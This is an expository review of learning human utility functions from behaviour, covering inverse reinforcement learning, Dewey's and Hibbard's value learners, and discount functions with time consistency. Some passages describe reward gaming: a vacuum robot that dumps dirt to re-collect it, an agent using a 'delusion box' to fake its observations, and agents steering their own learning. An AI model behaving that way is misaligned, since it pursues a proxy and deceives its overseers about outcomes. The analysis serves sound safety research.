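# Learning human utility functions from behaviour: formal frameworks for time dependence and discounting

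## What it means to learn a utility function from behaviour

Value learning means building an agent, usually a computer program, that uses evidence to infer what a person wants and then acts to bring it about. The evidence is most often behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, the jobs a worker accepts or the treatments a doctor prescribes. The agent tries to infer a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete course of events, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. Economists have estimated such functions from people's choices since the 1970s. Computer scientists took up the same problem in the late 1990s under the name *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL).

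The agent has to infer a utility function from a person's behaviour and then optimise its own behaviour for that function. Google Maps has done both. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and computer-science literatures, Google Maps engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They then computed routes that scored well on the estimated preferences, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%. An agent can infer the wrong utility function and plan well for it, or infer the right one and plan badly. It also does not have to settle on one function before it acts. Daniel Dewey's value learner (2011) weighs many candidate functions by their probability.

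### Why infer a utility function at all

For some tasks, the designer can write the objective down. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that trained on that score by playing themselves now beat every human. Few other aims come with such a score. Nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples Rawat and Rust repeat from the robotics literature, and plausible attempts go wrong. In a textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. In a milder case, racing agents trained on lap time alone matched human speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way, which suggests that human drivers care about more than lap time.

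Small errors in a hand-written objective can therefore have large effects. *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that machine learning might find the right objective from data, since it is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of them. One reader objected in the comments that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify what counts as the human in the data and what to do when the human is inconsistent, and many different goals are compatible with the same actions. The objection is sound insofar as learning from data still requires an account of how what people value produces what they do, although it can remove the need for a list of what they value.

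Economists also learn utility functions to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past data give little idea of what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what the same people would do under other rates. In these calculations, a lower tax on cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A summary of past behaviour could not have supported this calculation, because behaviour would change with the tax.

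### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose that Ana decides each evening whether to go to bed early or stay up late with a film. A *state* describes her situation at one moment, which in this example is either rested or tired. An *action* is one of her options, early or late. If she goes to bed early, she is rested the next day, and if she stays up late, she is tired. A *history* is a sequence of states and actions, such as rested, late, tired, early. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Always going to bed early is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss every evening.

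A *reward function* r(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. If a rested day is worth 4 to Ana, a tired day is worth 0, and a late evening adds 3, then staying up after a rested day brings 7 and going to bed early brings 4. To complete the model, the designer adds the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The result is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

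The *return* of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, three early nights starting from a rested day give a return of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84, while one late night followed by two early ones gives 7 + 0 + 3.24 = 10.24. The return is a utility function in the sense given above because it ranks whole histories.

The *value function* V(s) is the highest expected return that Ana can get from state s onwards. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected return if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each defines the other:

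Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over the available actions

For Ana, V(rested) = 40 and V(tired) = 36. On a rested day, Q is 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40 for an early night and 7 + 0.9 × 36 = 39.4 for a late one. The early night is better by 0.6, because the film adds 3 to her reward this evening but lowers the discounted value from tomorrow onward by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

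People do not always take the best action, and a model that gave every lapse a probability of zero would fail at the first one. The usual remedy is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* choice rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The number β measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 Ana picks at random. At β = 1 she goes to bed early on about 65% of evenings, at β = 5 on about 95%, and as β grows without limit she always does. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, which is a common source of confusion between the two literatures.)

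Inference works backwards from behaviour to rewards. An observer who knows how sleep affects Ana counts her early and late nights, then looks for the rewards that would have made those counts likely.

### Two origins

The economic strand took its modern form from Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. The state in the model was the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping an old engine saved the price of a new one but meant higher running costs and a greater risk of a breakdown that would annoy passengers. Engineers had long solved the forward problem of computing the best replacement rule from known costs. Rust worked on what he called the "inverse" problem. He used ten years of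 monthly records on 104 buses to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions the best ones.

Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, tries different values for the unknown costs, solves the whole decision problem for each, and calculates how probable the actual replacements would be under that solution. For the newer buses, the estimates implied that Zurcher perceived monthly costs as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, so a bus with 300,000 miles cost $225 a month more than one with a fresh engine. These figures include passengers' annoyance, which account books don't record.

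The other strand began with a short conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), which posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a known reward by trial and error, whereas the inverse problem is to find the reward from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms, intended both for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Because a large set of them always does, they added a rule of thumb that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Two of their three algorithms need the complete policy,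 and the third needs only a finite sample of observed behaviour.

The economics and IRL strands developed separately but turned out to share a model. In the economists' version, a person always chooses the best option, but which option is best depends partly on passing whims or circumstances that the observer cannot see. In a leading version of IRL, the person has no hidden reasons and instead gets some extra reward for keeping their choices varied. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts lead to the same softmax rule and the same Q-function if the hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution (a particular bell-like curve) and the scales match. Under those conditions, no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish the two accounts. Economists still mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new public policy, while IRL researchers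 mostly want a machine that performs well.

### Imitation, task rewards and ambitious value learning

*Imitation learning* copies the policy directly from examples of states and actions, without inferring a utility function or assuming that the person is pursuing anything. An imitator of Ana would go to bed early on 65% of evenings. It does at best as well as she does, and the copied frequencies would be of little help if her employer moved her to night shifts.

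*Task-reward learning* infers a reward for one activity, such as driving or choosing a route, and optimises it. For this purpose, the inferred reward does not have to be the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's true reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, because a policy that collects the same discounted total of every feature as the expert earns the same return, whatever the weights are. The guarantee holds for the conditions in which the expert worked. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward estimated from city traffic may mix up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, so a car that optimises it may drive badly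 in the country.

*Ambitious value learning* seeks a utility function that covers what a person cares about in general, for a more capable agent to maximise. *What is ambitious value learning?* states the aim as exceeding human performance and making the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Matching the person's feature totals doesn't help with this. The agent needs a model of Ana's mistakes to judge which of her late nights express a love of films and which are lapses she would rather have avoided. A commenter on the essay proposed first learning how people want their lives to go, then inferring the rest only from lives that went that way. This assumes that people can err in anything they do except describing the life they want, and the commenter conceded that he was probably mistaken about the life he wanted too.

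The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person into any simulated situation with false memories of their life before it, because its question is whether behaviour could define the right objective even in principle. An agent with ordinary limits would face further problems, for instance if it acted on an estimate that had not yet settled, or met situations unlike any in its data.

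### Why time cannot be left out

Any model of this kind has to specify when each reward occurs. If Ana benefits from sleep the next day, the model discounts that benefit. If she also enjoys looking forward to it as she turns out the light, that part of the reward is not discounted. Rewards may also depend on earlier events. For example, Ana probably enjoys a third film in three nights less than the first. To represent this with a reward that depends only on today's state and action, the designer has to include her recent late nights in the state. The alternative is to define utility over whole histories.

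How much a person discounts the future matters just as much, because an error in the discount factor becomes an error in the inferred reward. Ana's 65% of early nights fit a discount factor of 0.9 and a rested day worth 4 exactly as well as a discount factor of 0.5 and a rested day worth 7.2. The bus cost estimates above also depend on the discount factor. They assume a monthly factor of 0.9999, at which Zurcher cares about next year nearly as much as about this month. When Rust set the factor to 0, the estimated rise in costs with mileage became about 23 times as steep, going from 4.8 to 109.9 in the model's units. A manager who considers only the present month replaces an engine only when that month's running costs exceed the full price of replacement, so costs must rise very fast with mileage to explain why he replaces any.

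The records favoured the far-sighted model, though not overwhelmingly (p = 0.03 for the newer buses), and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted about as well as 0.9999. Rust relied partly on common sense to reject a factor of 0, which implied an implausible rise in costs. Using a single factor γ also means assuming that each further step of delay reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion. Under some other patterns of discounting, a person's plans change merely because the date comes closer.

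Finally, the modeller has to decide whether to treat the person's values as fixed. In the example, Ana's rewards are identical every night, and Rust likewise gave Zurcher one set of costs for ten years. If Ana cares more about sleep at forty than she did at twenty, a single estimate from her behaviour at both ages may not describe her accurately at either. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objected that someone who has different experiences in each simulated life becomes a different person with different values, so observing all the lives cannot yield one consistent utility function. In reply, a participant suggested starting from the person as they are today, memories included, but granted that this starting point seems somewhat arbitrary. They also granted that a person's values may be unsettled from today onwards too, depending for instance on which moral arguments they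 happen to hear.

A designer therefore has to decide what the utility function takes as input, how it treats delay and how it leads to choices. The next steps are to infer the function from behaviour and check what the data could determine. The designer then has to decide which moment's values the agent should serve, and how the agent should itself discount and act on what it has learned.

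## Writing down the agent and what its utility function is about

### Dewey's value learner

A standard reinforcement learning agent receives a reward as part of its input and acts to maximize the total reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that a highly capable agent of this kind would often work at cross-purposes with people, because it pursues the reward itself rather than what its designers meant the reward to encourage. He proposed agents that learn a utility function instead. *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who sometimes says "friendly". A reinforcement learner tries to make the owner say the word as often as possible, while a value learner treats the word as a clue to what the owner values and so may do things for which it expects no praise.

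Dewey's agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o, and the sequence of actions and observations so far is its *interaction history* h. The designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which gives a number U(h′) to every complete history h′. The designer also supplies two probability distributions. P(h′|h,a) is the probability that the agent ends up with the complete history h′ if it takes action a now and continues to choose well afterwards. P(U|h′) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the evidence in h′. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

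Σ P(h′|h,a) Σ P(U|h′) U(h′)

where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over the pool.

Suppose a household robot can bring a person tea or coffee, and on present evidence she wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. One function in the pool gives 1 to any history in which the robot brings tea and 0 to any in which it brings coffee. The other does the reverse. Both subtract 0.05 if the robot first asks her which she wants. Without asking, bringing tea has an expected utility of 0.6 and bringing coffee 0.4. If the robot asks and she answers truthfully, it brings the right drink and gets a utility of 0.95. Asking would have the highest expected utility for any penalty below 0.4.

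The robot asks only because the formula scores each future with the probabilities that would hold if that future came about. The forum essay *value learners and wireheading* also points out this feature. With its present probabilities, the robot would value the history "ask, hear 'coffee', bring coffee" at 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. Its best plan after asking would be to bring tea regardless of the answer, for 0.55. That is 0.05 less than bringing tea without asking, so it would skip the question. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) applied similar reasoning to interviews about preferences. An interviewer with a probability distribution over people's utility functions can compute the value of each possible question and ask the ones with the largest effect on the decision. The drawback is that the robot's own actions affect what evidence it gets. Armstrong (2015) worked out in *Motivated Value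 Selection* when this gives an agent a motive to steer its own learning.

### Utility over interaction histories

Dewey's candidate functions take the whole interaction history as input, so they can express preferences that depend on earlier events, like Ana's declining enjoyment of late films. However, there may be no best policy when histories have no last step.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives each one a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, and maximises expected discounted reward. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if a long enough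 opening stretch of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. In their example of what goes wrong without continuity, an agent that doesn't discount receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever gives nothing. A discount function whose weights have a finite sum removes the problem.

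Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history and then stop, and no algorithm can remove them all. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. The utility function must then score histories that end, and if death scores 0, an agent whose rewards are all negative will prefer to die. Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they compute expected utility by assuming the worst continuation.

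The two interpretations can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t. If the end of the history means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst possible reward, 1 per step, from then on, always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for a broad class of utility functions, this pessimism makes expected utility easier to approximate by computer, but they don't claim that it is the right response to ignorance.

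### Utility over states of a learned model

A more serious problem is that interaction histories describe the world only as the agent observes it. A robot whose utility function rewards the sight of a contented tea drinker could do equally well by looking at a picture of one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses a version of this problem by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a *delusion box* that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that an agent that maximises an observed reward will use the box. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the box exists, and can earn an average of 0.8 per step without it. Inside the box the reward is always 1, so using it is worth at least 0.95. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents whose goal is to observe something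 in particular or to predict their observations correctly.

Ideally, utility would depend on the state of the environment, such as whether the person really has the drink she wants. No agent has direct access to that state, so Hibbard proposed that the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's states.

To find the model, the agent compares programs that could have produced its history. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a program q after history h is

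P(q|h) = P(h|q) ρ(q) / P(h)

where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. P(h) is the same for every program, so the most probable model is the one with the largest P(h|q) ρ(q). Hibbard sets ρ(q) to 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits, and each additional bit therefore halves the prior. Take a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin gives them 0.125, so after three observations the coin is the better model if its program is even one bit shorter.

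The winning model, q₀, has internal states that the agent cannot see, and a single interaction history h is usually compatible with several histories z of those states. The designer defines a utility u(h,z) that depends on both. Since the agent knows h but not z, it takes the average over z:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q₀) u(h,z)

This is a *conditional utility function* with two arguments. It scores what happened in the environment given what the agent has done and seen. If the model implies a 90% chance that the person has the drink she wants, the history has utility 0.9, even if the robot's camera currently shows something else. To plan, the agent sums u(h) over future steps with discount weights, as it would sum rewards.

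One of Hibbard's two worked examples shows how this affects the delusion box. A switch in the environment is set to on or off at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the present setting. It can observe the switch, but it can also overwrite its own reading. If it leaves the reading alone, it can predict the setting with certainty on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it must guess every time and averages 0.5. It can learn that the switch and the reading are different things because the true setting reappears whenever it stops overwriting, which means something other than the reading must have stored the setting.

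In general, the agent's model represents a falsified observation as the result of the agent's own action. The falsification does not make the desired state more probable, and it deprives the agent of information it could have used to bring that state about. Hibbard demonstrated this for his two examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also noted an exception for an agent that has an accurate model of a deterministic environment. Such an agent can predict everything without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. It would gain nothing by deceiving itself, but its utility function would not prevent it from doing so.

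Model error is a greater weakness. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can refer to the environment only through descriptions that the agent will later match to parts of the model. Hibbard mentions a function that is worth 1 when "John Smith" is healthy. The description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing, and the matches may change as the agent learns. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write such a function. The model itself may also be wrong. In Hibbard's other example, one variable breaks its regular pattern at random on 1% of steps. If the breaks coincide with one of the agent's actions, the agent may infer that the action causes them. Longer training makes this unlikely, but until the agent discovers the error, it will maximise utility in a world that differs from the real one.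 The danger is greater because the agent relies on only the most probable model. If one model has a probability of 0.55 and a rival has 0.45, the agent computes its utility as though the first were certain.

Hibbard also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent would not rewrite its own utility function, because it judges every rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, point out that such results also require a utility function that does not favour modification, and that a learned function may fail this condition.

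Hibbard's function is written in advance, apart from the matching, whereas Dewey's agent learns which function to use. Bostrom's version of the value learner, which *Superintelligence 21* discusses, combines learning with utilities over worlds. It replaces the complete history with a possible world w, and makes the probability of each utility function depend on that world:

Σ P(w|h,a) Σ P(U|w) U(w)

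What the person wants is then another fact about the world. The robot cannot change that fact by tampering with its own camera, although it might still change it by influencing the person. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) later added a third argument to his function to specify which moment's human values the agent should apply.

### Choosing the pool

Dewey's definition works with any pool of utility functions, so the designer has to choose the pool. One option is to write a list. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses a list of 526 functions for how people value social outcomes, generated by switching 17 features on or off. These features include whether losses count differently from gains and whether the value of a payoff can rise less than proportionately with its size. A list like this is easy to work with, but any function missing from it has a probability of zero,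 and no evidence can raise that.

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, proposed a far more general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. It puts a simplicity prior over the programs that could generate the person's rewards. Priors of this kind go back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in 1964. They usually give a program p of length |p| a weight of 2^−|p|, so that after observing behaviour b, an agent would calculate

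P(p|b) ∝ 2^−|p| P(b|p)

where P(b|p) is the probability that a person with those rewards would behave in that way. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program explain the behaviour equally well, the shorter one is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. The prior therefore favours the hypothesis that someone who drank tea on each of the last ninety mornings likes tea over the hypothesis that she liked it on exactly those mornings and will want coffee from tomorrow.

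No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. It would have to run every program to find out what rewards each one generates, but some programs never finish, and no algorithm can decide in general which ones those are. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) gives this undecidability of the *halting problem* as the reason why AIXI-style agents are not finitely computable either. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer and rank those that had produced an answer, but however long it ran, a short program still running might later overturn the ranking. One way around this is Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs and, as Hibbard notes, makes it possible to find the most probable explanation of a history in finite time. Another is to search only programs below some maximum length.

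Even a perfect calculation would rest on the assumption that simpler reward programs are more likely to be true of people, which is far from obvious. A person may care about burgers, free speech, tigers and a football team's results, and no short principle seems to generate that list.

### The objection from the structure of values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks that the list only looks arbitrary because utility functions leave out how values depend on one another. He points out that people care about many things they never get a chance to show. He himself would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Anyone could guess this, because scorpions threaten other things that people value, such as their health. A learner that only records how much a person values each outcome cannot make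 the same inference.

His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can record that she values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o as its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes x that she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o,x)

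Suppose catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 8%. If vaccination has no value in itself, its total value to her is −10 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.20 = 1.2. If she were already immune, its total value would be 0. An agent that watched her get the injection and inferred that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself would not expect immunity to change the value, and would have no reason to think she wants to avoid flu.

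*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) lists several other things that utility functions leave out. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one test, children receive whichever tray of treats they do not point at. Many three-year-olds still point at the fuller tray and so get fewer treats, but it would be strange to conclude that they prefer fewer. Wanting and liking also involve different processes in the brain, and Sotala suspects that the things people both want and like matter more than those they merely want.

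Sotala uses American property law to illustrate how values apply to a new situation. The law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A learner that had stored the preference for unlimited ownership without the reasons behind it could not have inferred this.

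A defender of utility functions can answer the vaccine example by separating rewards from values, as a Markov decision process already does. If the reward function penalises flu and the model includes the vaccine's effect on the risk, vaccination gets a high Q-value without any reward of its own. An agent would have to consider both the hypothesis that Miriam wants to avoid flu and the hypothesis that she enjoys being vaccinated, and look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as whether she would skip the vaccine if she were immune. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning with a world model has the basic tools for this, so his criticism applies more to how researchers usually infer rewards than to utility functions themselves. The same reply covers much of the landownership case. A utility function over complete histories can score a world with aeroplanes, but it is hard to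 learn that score from people who have never seen an aeroplane.

The designer can also build structure into the pool, as *Utilities as Random Variables* does by composing each person's utility function from smaller *subutility functions*. An interviewer then needs to ask only as many questions as the model has parameters, and can compute the utilities of all the remaining outcomes from the answers. This helps more with new combinations of familiar components than with outcomes that contain new ones.

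Inner conflict is harder to accommodate. A defender can say that the children prefer more treats and point at the wrong tray because they lack self-control, which moves the problem from the utility function to the account of how people choose. This works for the children because everyone agrees which behaviour is the mistake, but people don't agree on that about every addict. Hibbard argues that an agent can't choose a best outcome if its preferences have gaps or cycles, and that a utility function can express any complete and consistent ranking. This is a good reason for the agent to use a utility function, but it doesn't show that the person has one to be learned. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that people may have independent objectives that cannot be reduced to one another, in which case any single ranking would misrepresent them.

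Sotala's alternative treats values as concepts that past rewards have linked to good or bad feelings. His value learner would also end up ranking outcomes, using a map of these concepts for each person. He admits that the framework does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. For now, it mostly describes what a better pool should contain rather than replacing the pool.

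### What counts as evidence

Dewey's value learner can learn any utility function in its pool, provided that the designer specifies what counts as evidence. This specification is the only link between behaviour and utility. By Bayes' theorem, P(U|h) is proportional to P(U) P(h|U), so the designer must supply P(h|U), the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had utility function U. The definition of the agent does not include this probability.

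The tea example avoided the issue by assuming a truthful answer. Suppose instead that the robot offers a tray with both drinks and the person takes coffee. If people take the drink they want 90% of the time, the probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. If she takes the nearest cup, the probability stays at 0.4. If she politely leaves her favourite for the next guest 90% of the time, it falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.54), or about 0.07. The robot's pool, prior and observation are the same in all three cases, but it brings coffee next time only in the first.

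The robot could not learn which assumption is correct from more observations of the same kind. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the general point that an observer can infer nothing about a person's reward function from behaviour without some assumption about how the person departs from rationality. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, this assumption is a separate model of choice inside P(h|U), such as the softmax rule, and a researcher can replace it without changing how the Bayesian update works. To apply the softmax rule to choices with delayed effects, such as Ana's late nights, the agent also has to know how heavily the person discounts the future.

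## Choosing a discount function that keeps plans consistent

A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives t steps from now. Most designers use exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t, partly because it makes the mathematics easy. A more fundamental reason to use it is that, if weights depend only on delay, it is the only kind of discounting that is *time consistent*, meaning that a plan that is best now is still best when its later steps arrive. If weights may also depend on the date or on what the agent does, many other kinds are consistent too.

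### Reasons to discount

The discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, weights each reward and adds up the results. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives several reasons for letting the weights fall with time. One is that an agent that never dies could otherwise collect an infinite total. A reward of 1 every day and a reward of 1 every other day both add up to infinity, so an agent comparing totals has no reason to choose the first. If the weight is multiplied by γ = 0.99 each day, the totals are 100 and about 50.

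Discounting can also represent the risk of dying. An agent with a 1% chance of dying at each step survives to collect a reward t steps away with probability 0.99^t, so it should act as if γ were 0.99. A fixed interest rate leads to the same formula. Many people also simply prefer to get good things sooner.

All these reasons concern the wait before a reward arrives, but rewards can also lose value afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) gives the example of cars on a used-car dealer's lot. Suppose the dealer discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step and every car keeps 80% of its value each step. Each purchase then counts for 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3.6 times its initial value. This multiplier is the same for every car, so the best policy is the same as if cars kept their value.

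### The main forms

| Form | Weight of a reward t steps away | Sum of the weights | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | Infinite | No |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t < H, otherwise 0 | H | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a fixed date m, then 0 | At most m | Yes |
| None | 1 | Infinite | Yes |

An agent with a constant horizon always looks H steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward as time passes. An agent with a fixed lifetime plans up to a set date, so it looks fewer steps ahead as that date approaches. This requires the designer to know the date in advance.

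Hyperbolic weights shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. With k = 0.2 per day, a reward of 1 every day for a century is worth about 45, and the total grows without limit as the period lengthens. Raising the denominator to any power above 1 makes the sum finite. Where the sum is infinite, Lattimore and Hutter consider only environments in which the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero.

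A designer can also skip discounting and build timing and risk into the rewards. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant and more flexible, but it removes a direct way to control how short-sighted the agent is. If the rewards don't shrink toward zero over time, the designer could compare long-run averages instead of totals. But no finite stretch of time affects a long-run average, so a policy that wastes its first million steps can score as well as one that doesn't. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives axioms for two finer criteria that can distinguish between policies with equal averages.

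### How a plan reverses

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day makes exactly these choices. A month ahead, the larger sum is worth more:

110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.3, against 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.3

On the day of the first payment, the smaller sum is worth 100 and the larger one 110/1.2 = 91.7. The preference reverses five days earlier, when both options are worth 50.

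An exponential discounter cannot reverse in this way. She prefers the $110 if 110γ^31 is greater than 100γ^30, which is true whenever γ is above about 0.909. When the first payment falls due, she compares 110γ with 100, and the condition on γ is the same. (How well either formula describes real people is a separate matter, which depends on experiments.)

### The exact condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter study a more general model, in which the weights can change with the agent's age. People, for example, tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. Let D(k,t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward that arrives at step t. At each k there is a whole list of weights, one for every future date, which Lattimore and Hutter call a *discount vector*. At step k the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

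D(k,k) r(k) + D(k,k+1) r(k+1) + D(k,k+2) r(k+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if, in every possible environment and after every possible history, the vectors from all earlier steps recommend the same action as the present one.

Their main theorem is that plans stay consistent exactly when each later vector is a rescaling of the first. That is, for every k there is a number α(k) such that D(k,t) = α(k) D(1,t) for all dates t from k onwards.

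One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the best policy stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at date t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later date t₂, and that the rewards make it indifferent at step 1, so D(1,t₁) r₁ = D(1,t₂) r₂. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at step k, since otherwise a tiny change in one reward would make it prefer one option at step 1 and the other at step k. The ratio of the two weights is therefore the same at both steps. Because this holds for every pair of dates and the pairs overlap, the whole vector at step k is the vector at step 1 multiplied by a single scaling factor.

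The dollar example breaks this condition. From a month away, the weight on day 31 is 7/7.2 = 0.972 times the weight on day 30, but on day 30 it is 1/1.2 = 0.833 times as large. If the day-31 payment is between about $103 and $120, the person will therefore plan to wait for it but take the earlier payment when day 30 arrives. She would refuse $102 on both occasions and wait for $125 on both.

Robert Strotz's result of 1955 follows in a few lines. Suppose that only delay matters, so D(k,t) = d(t − k). Consistency requires the weights at step k + 1 to be some constant α times the weights at step k. For a reward that is n + 1 steps away at step k, and so n steps away at step k + 1, this means

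d(n) = α d(n + 1)

Each step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ = 1/α. This gives exponential discounting, d(n) = γ^n d(0).

Any weights give consistent plans if they depend only on the calendar date. The agent assigns a weight w(t) to each date and never revises it, so D(k,t) = w(t) at every step. A fixed lifetime is one example. A person could also use the hyperbolic formula if she always measured delay from the same starting date. On day 30 she would still value the $110 at 15.3 and the $100 at 14.3, and would wait the extra day as planned. A one-day delay reduces a reward's value by 17% at the start but by less than 3% by day 30, so she becomes steadily more patient. Her starting date is arbitrary, and someone who began on another day would make different choices. Exponential discounting avoids this problem because changing the starting date multiplies every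 weight by the same factor, which leaves choices unchanged.

### Postponing a reward for ever

Inconsistency can lose an agent much more than $10. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows as the agent waits. It is 1/2 if collected immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on towards 1.

Suppose the agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the present step and the next one and ignores later steps. It compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the following one, so it never collects anything.

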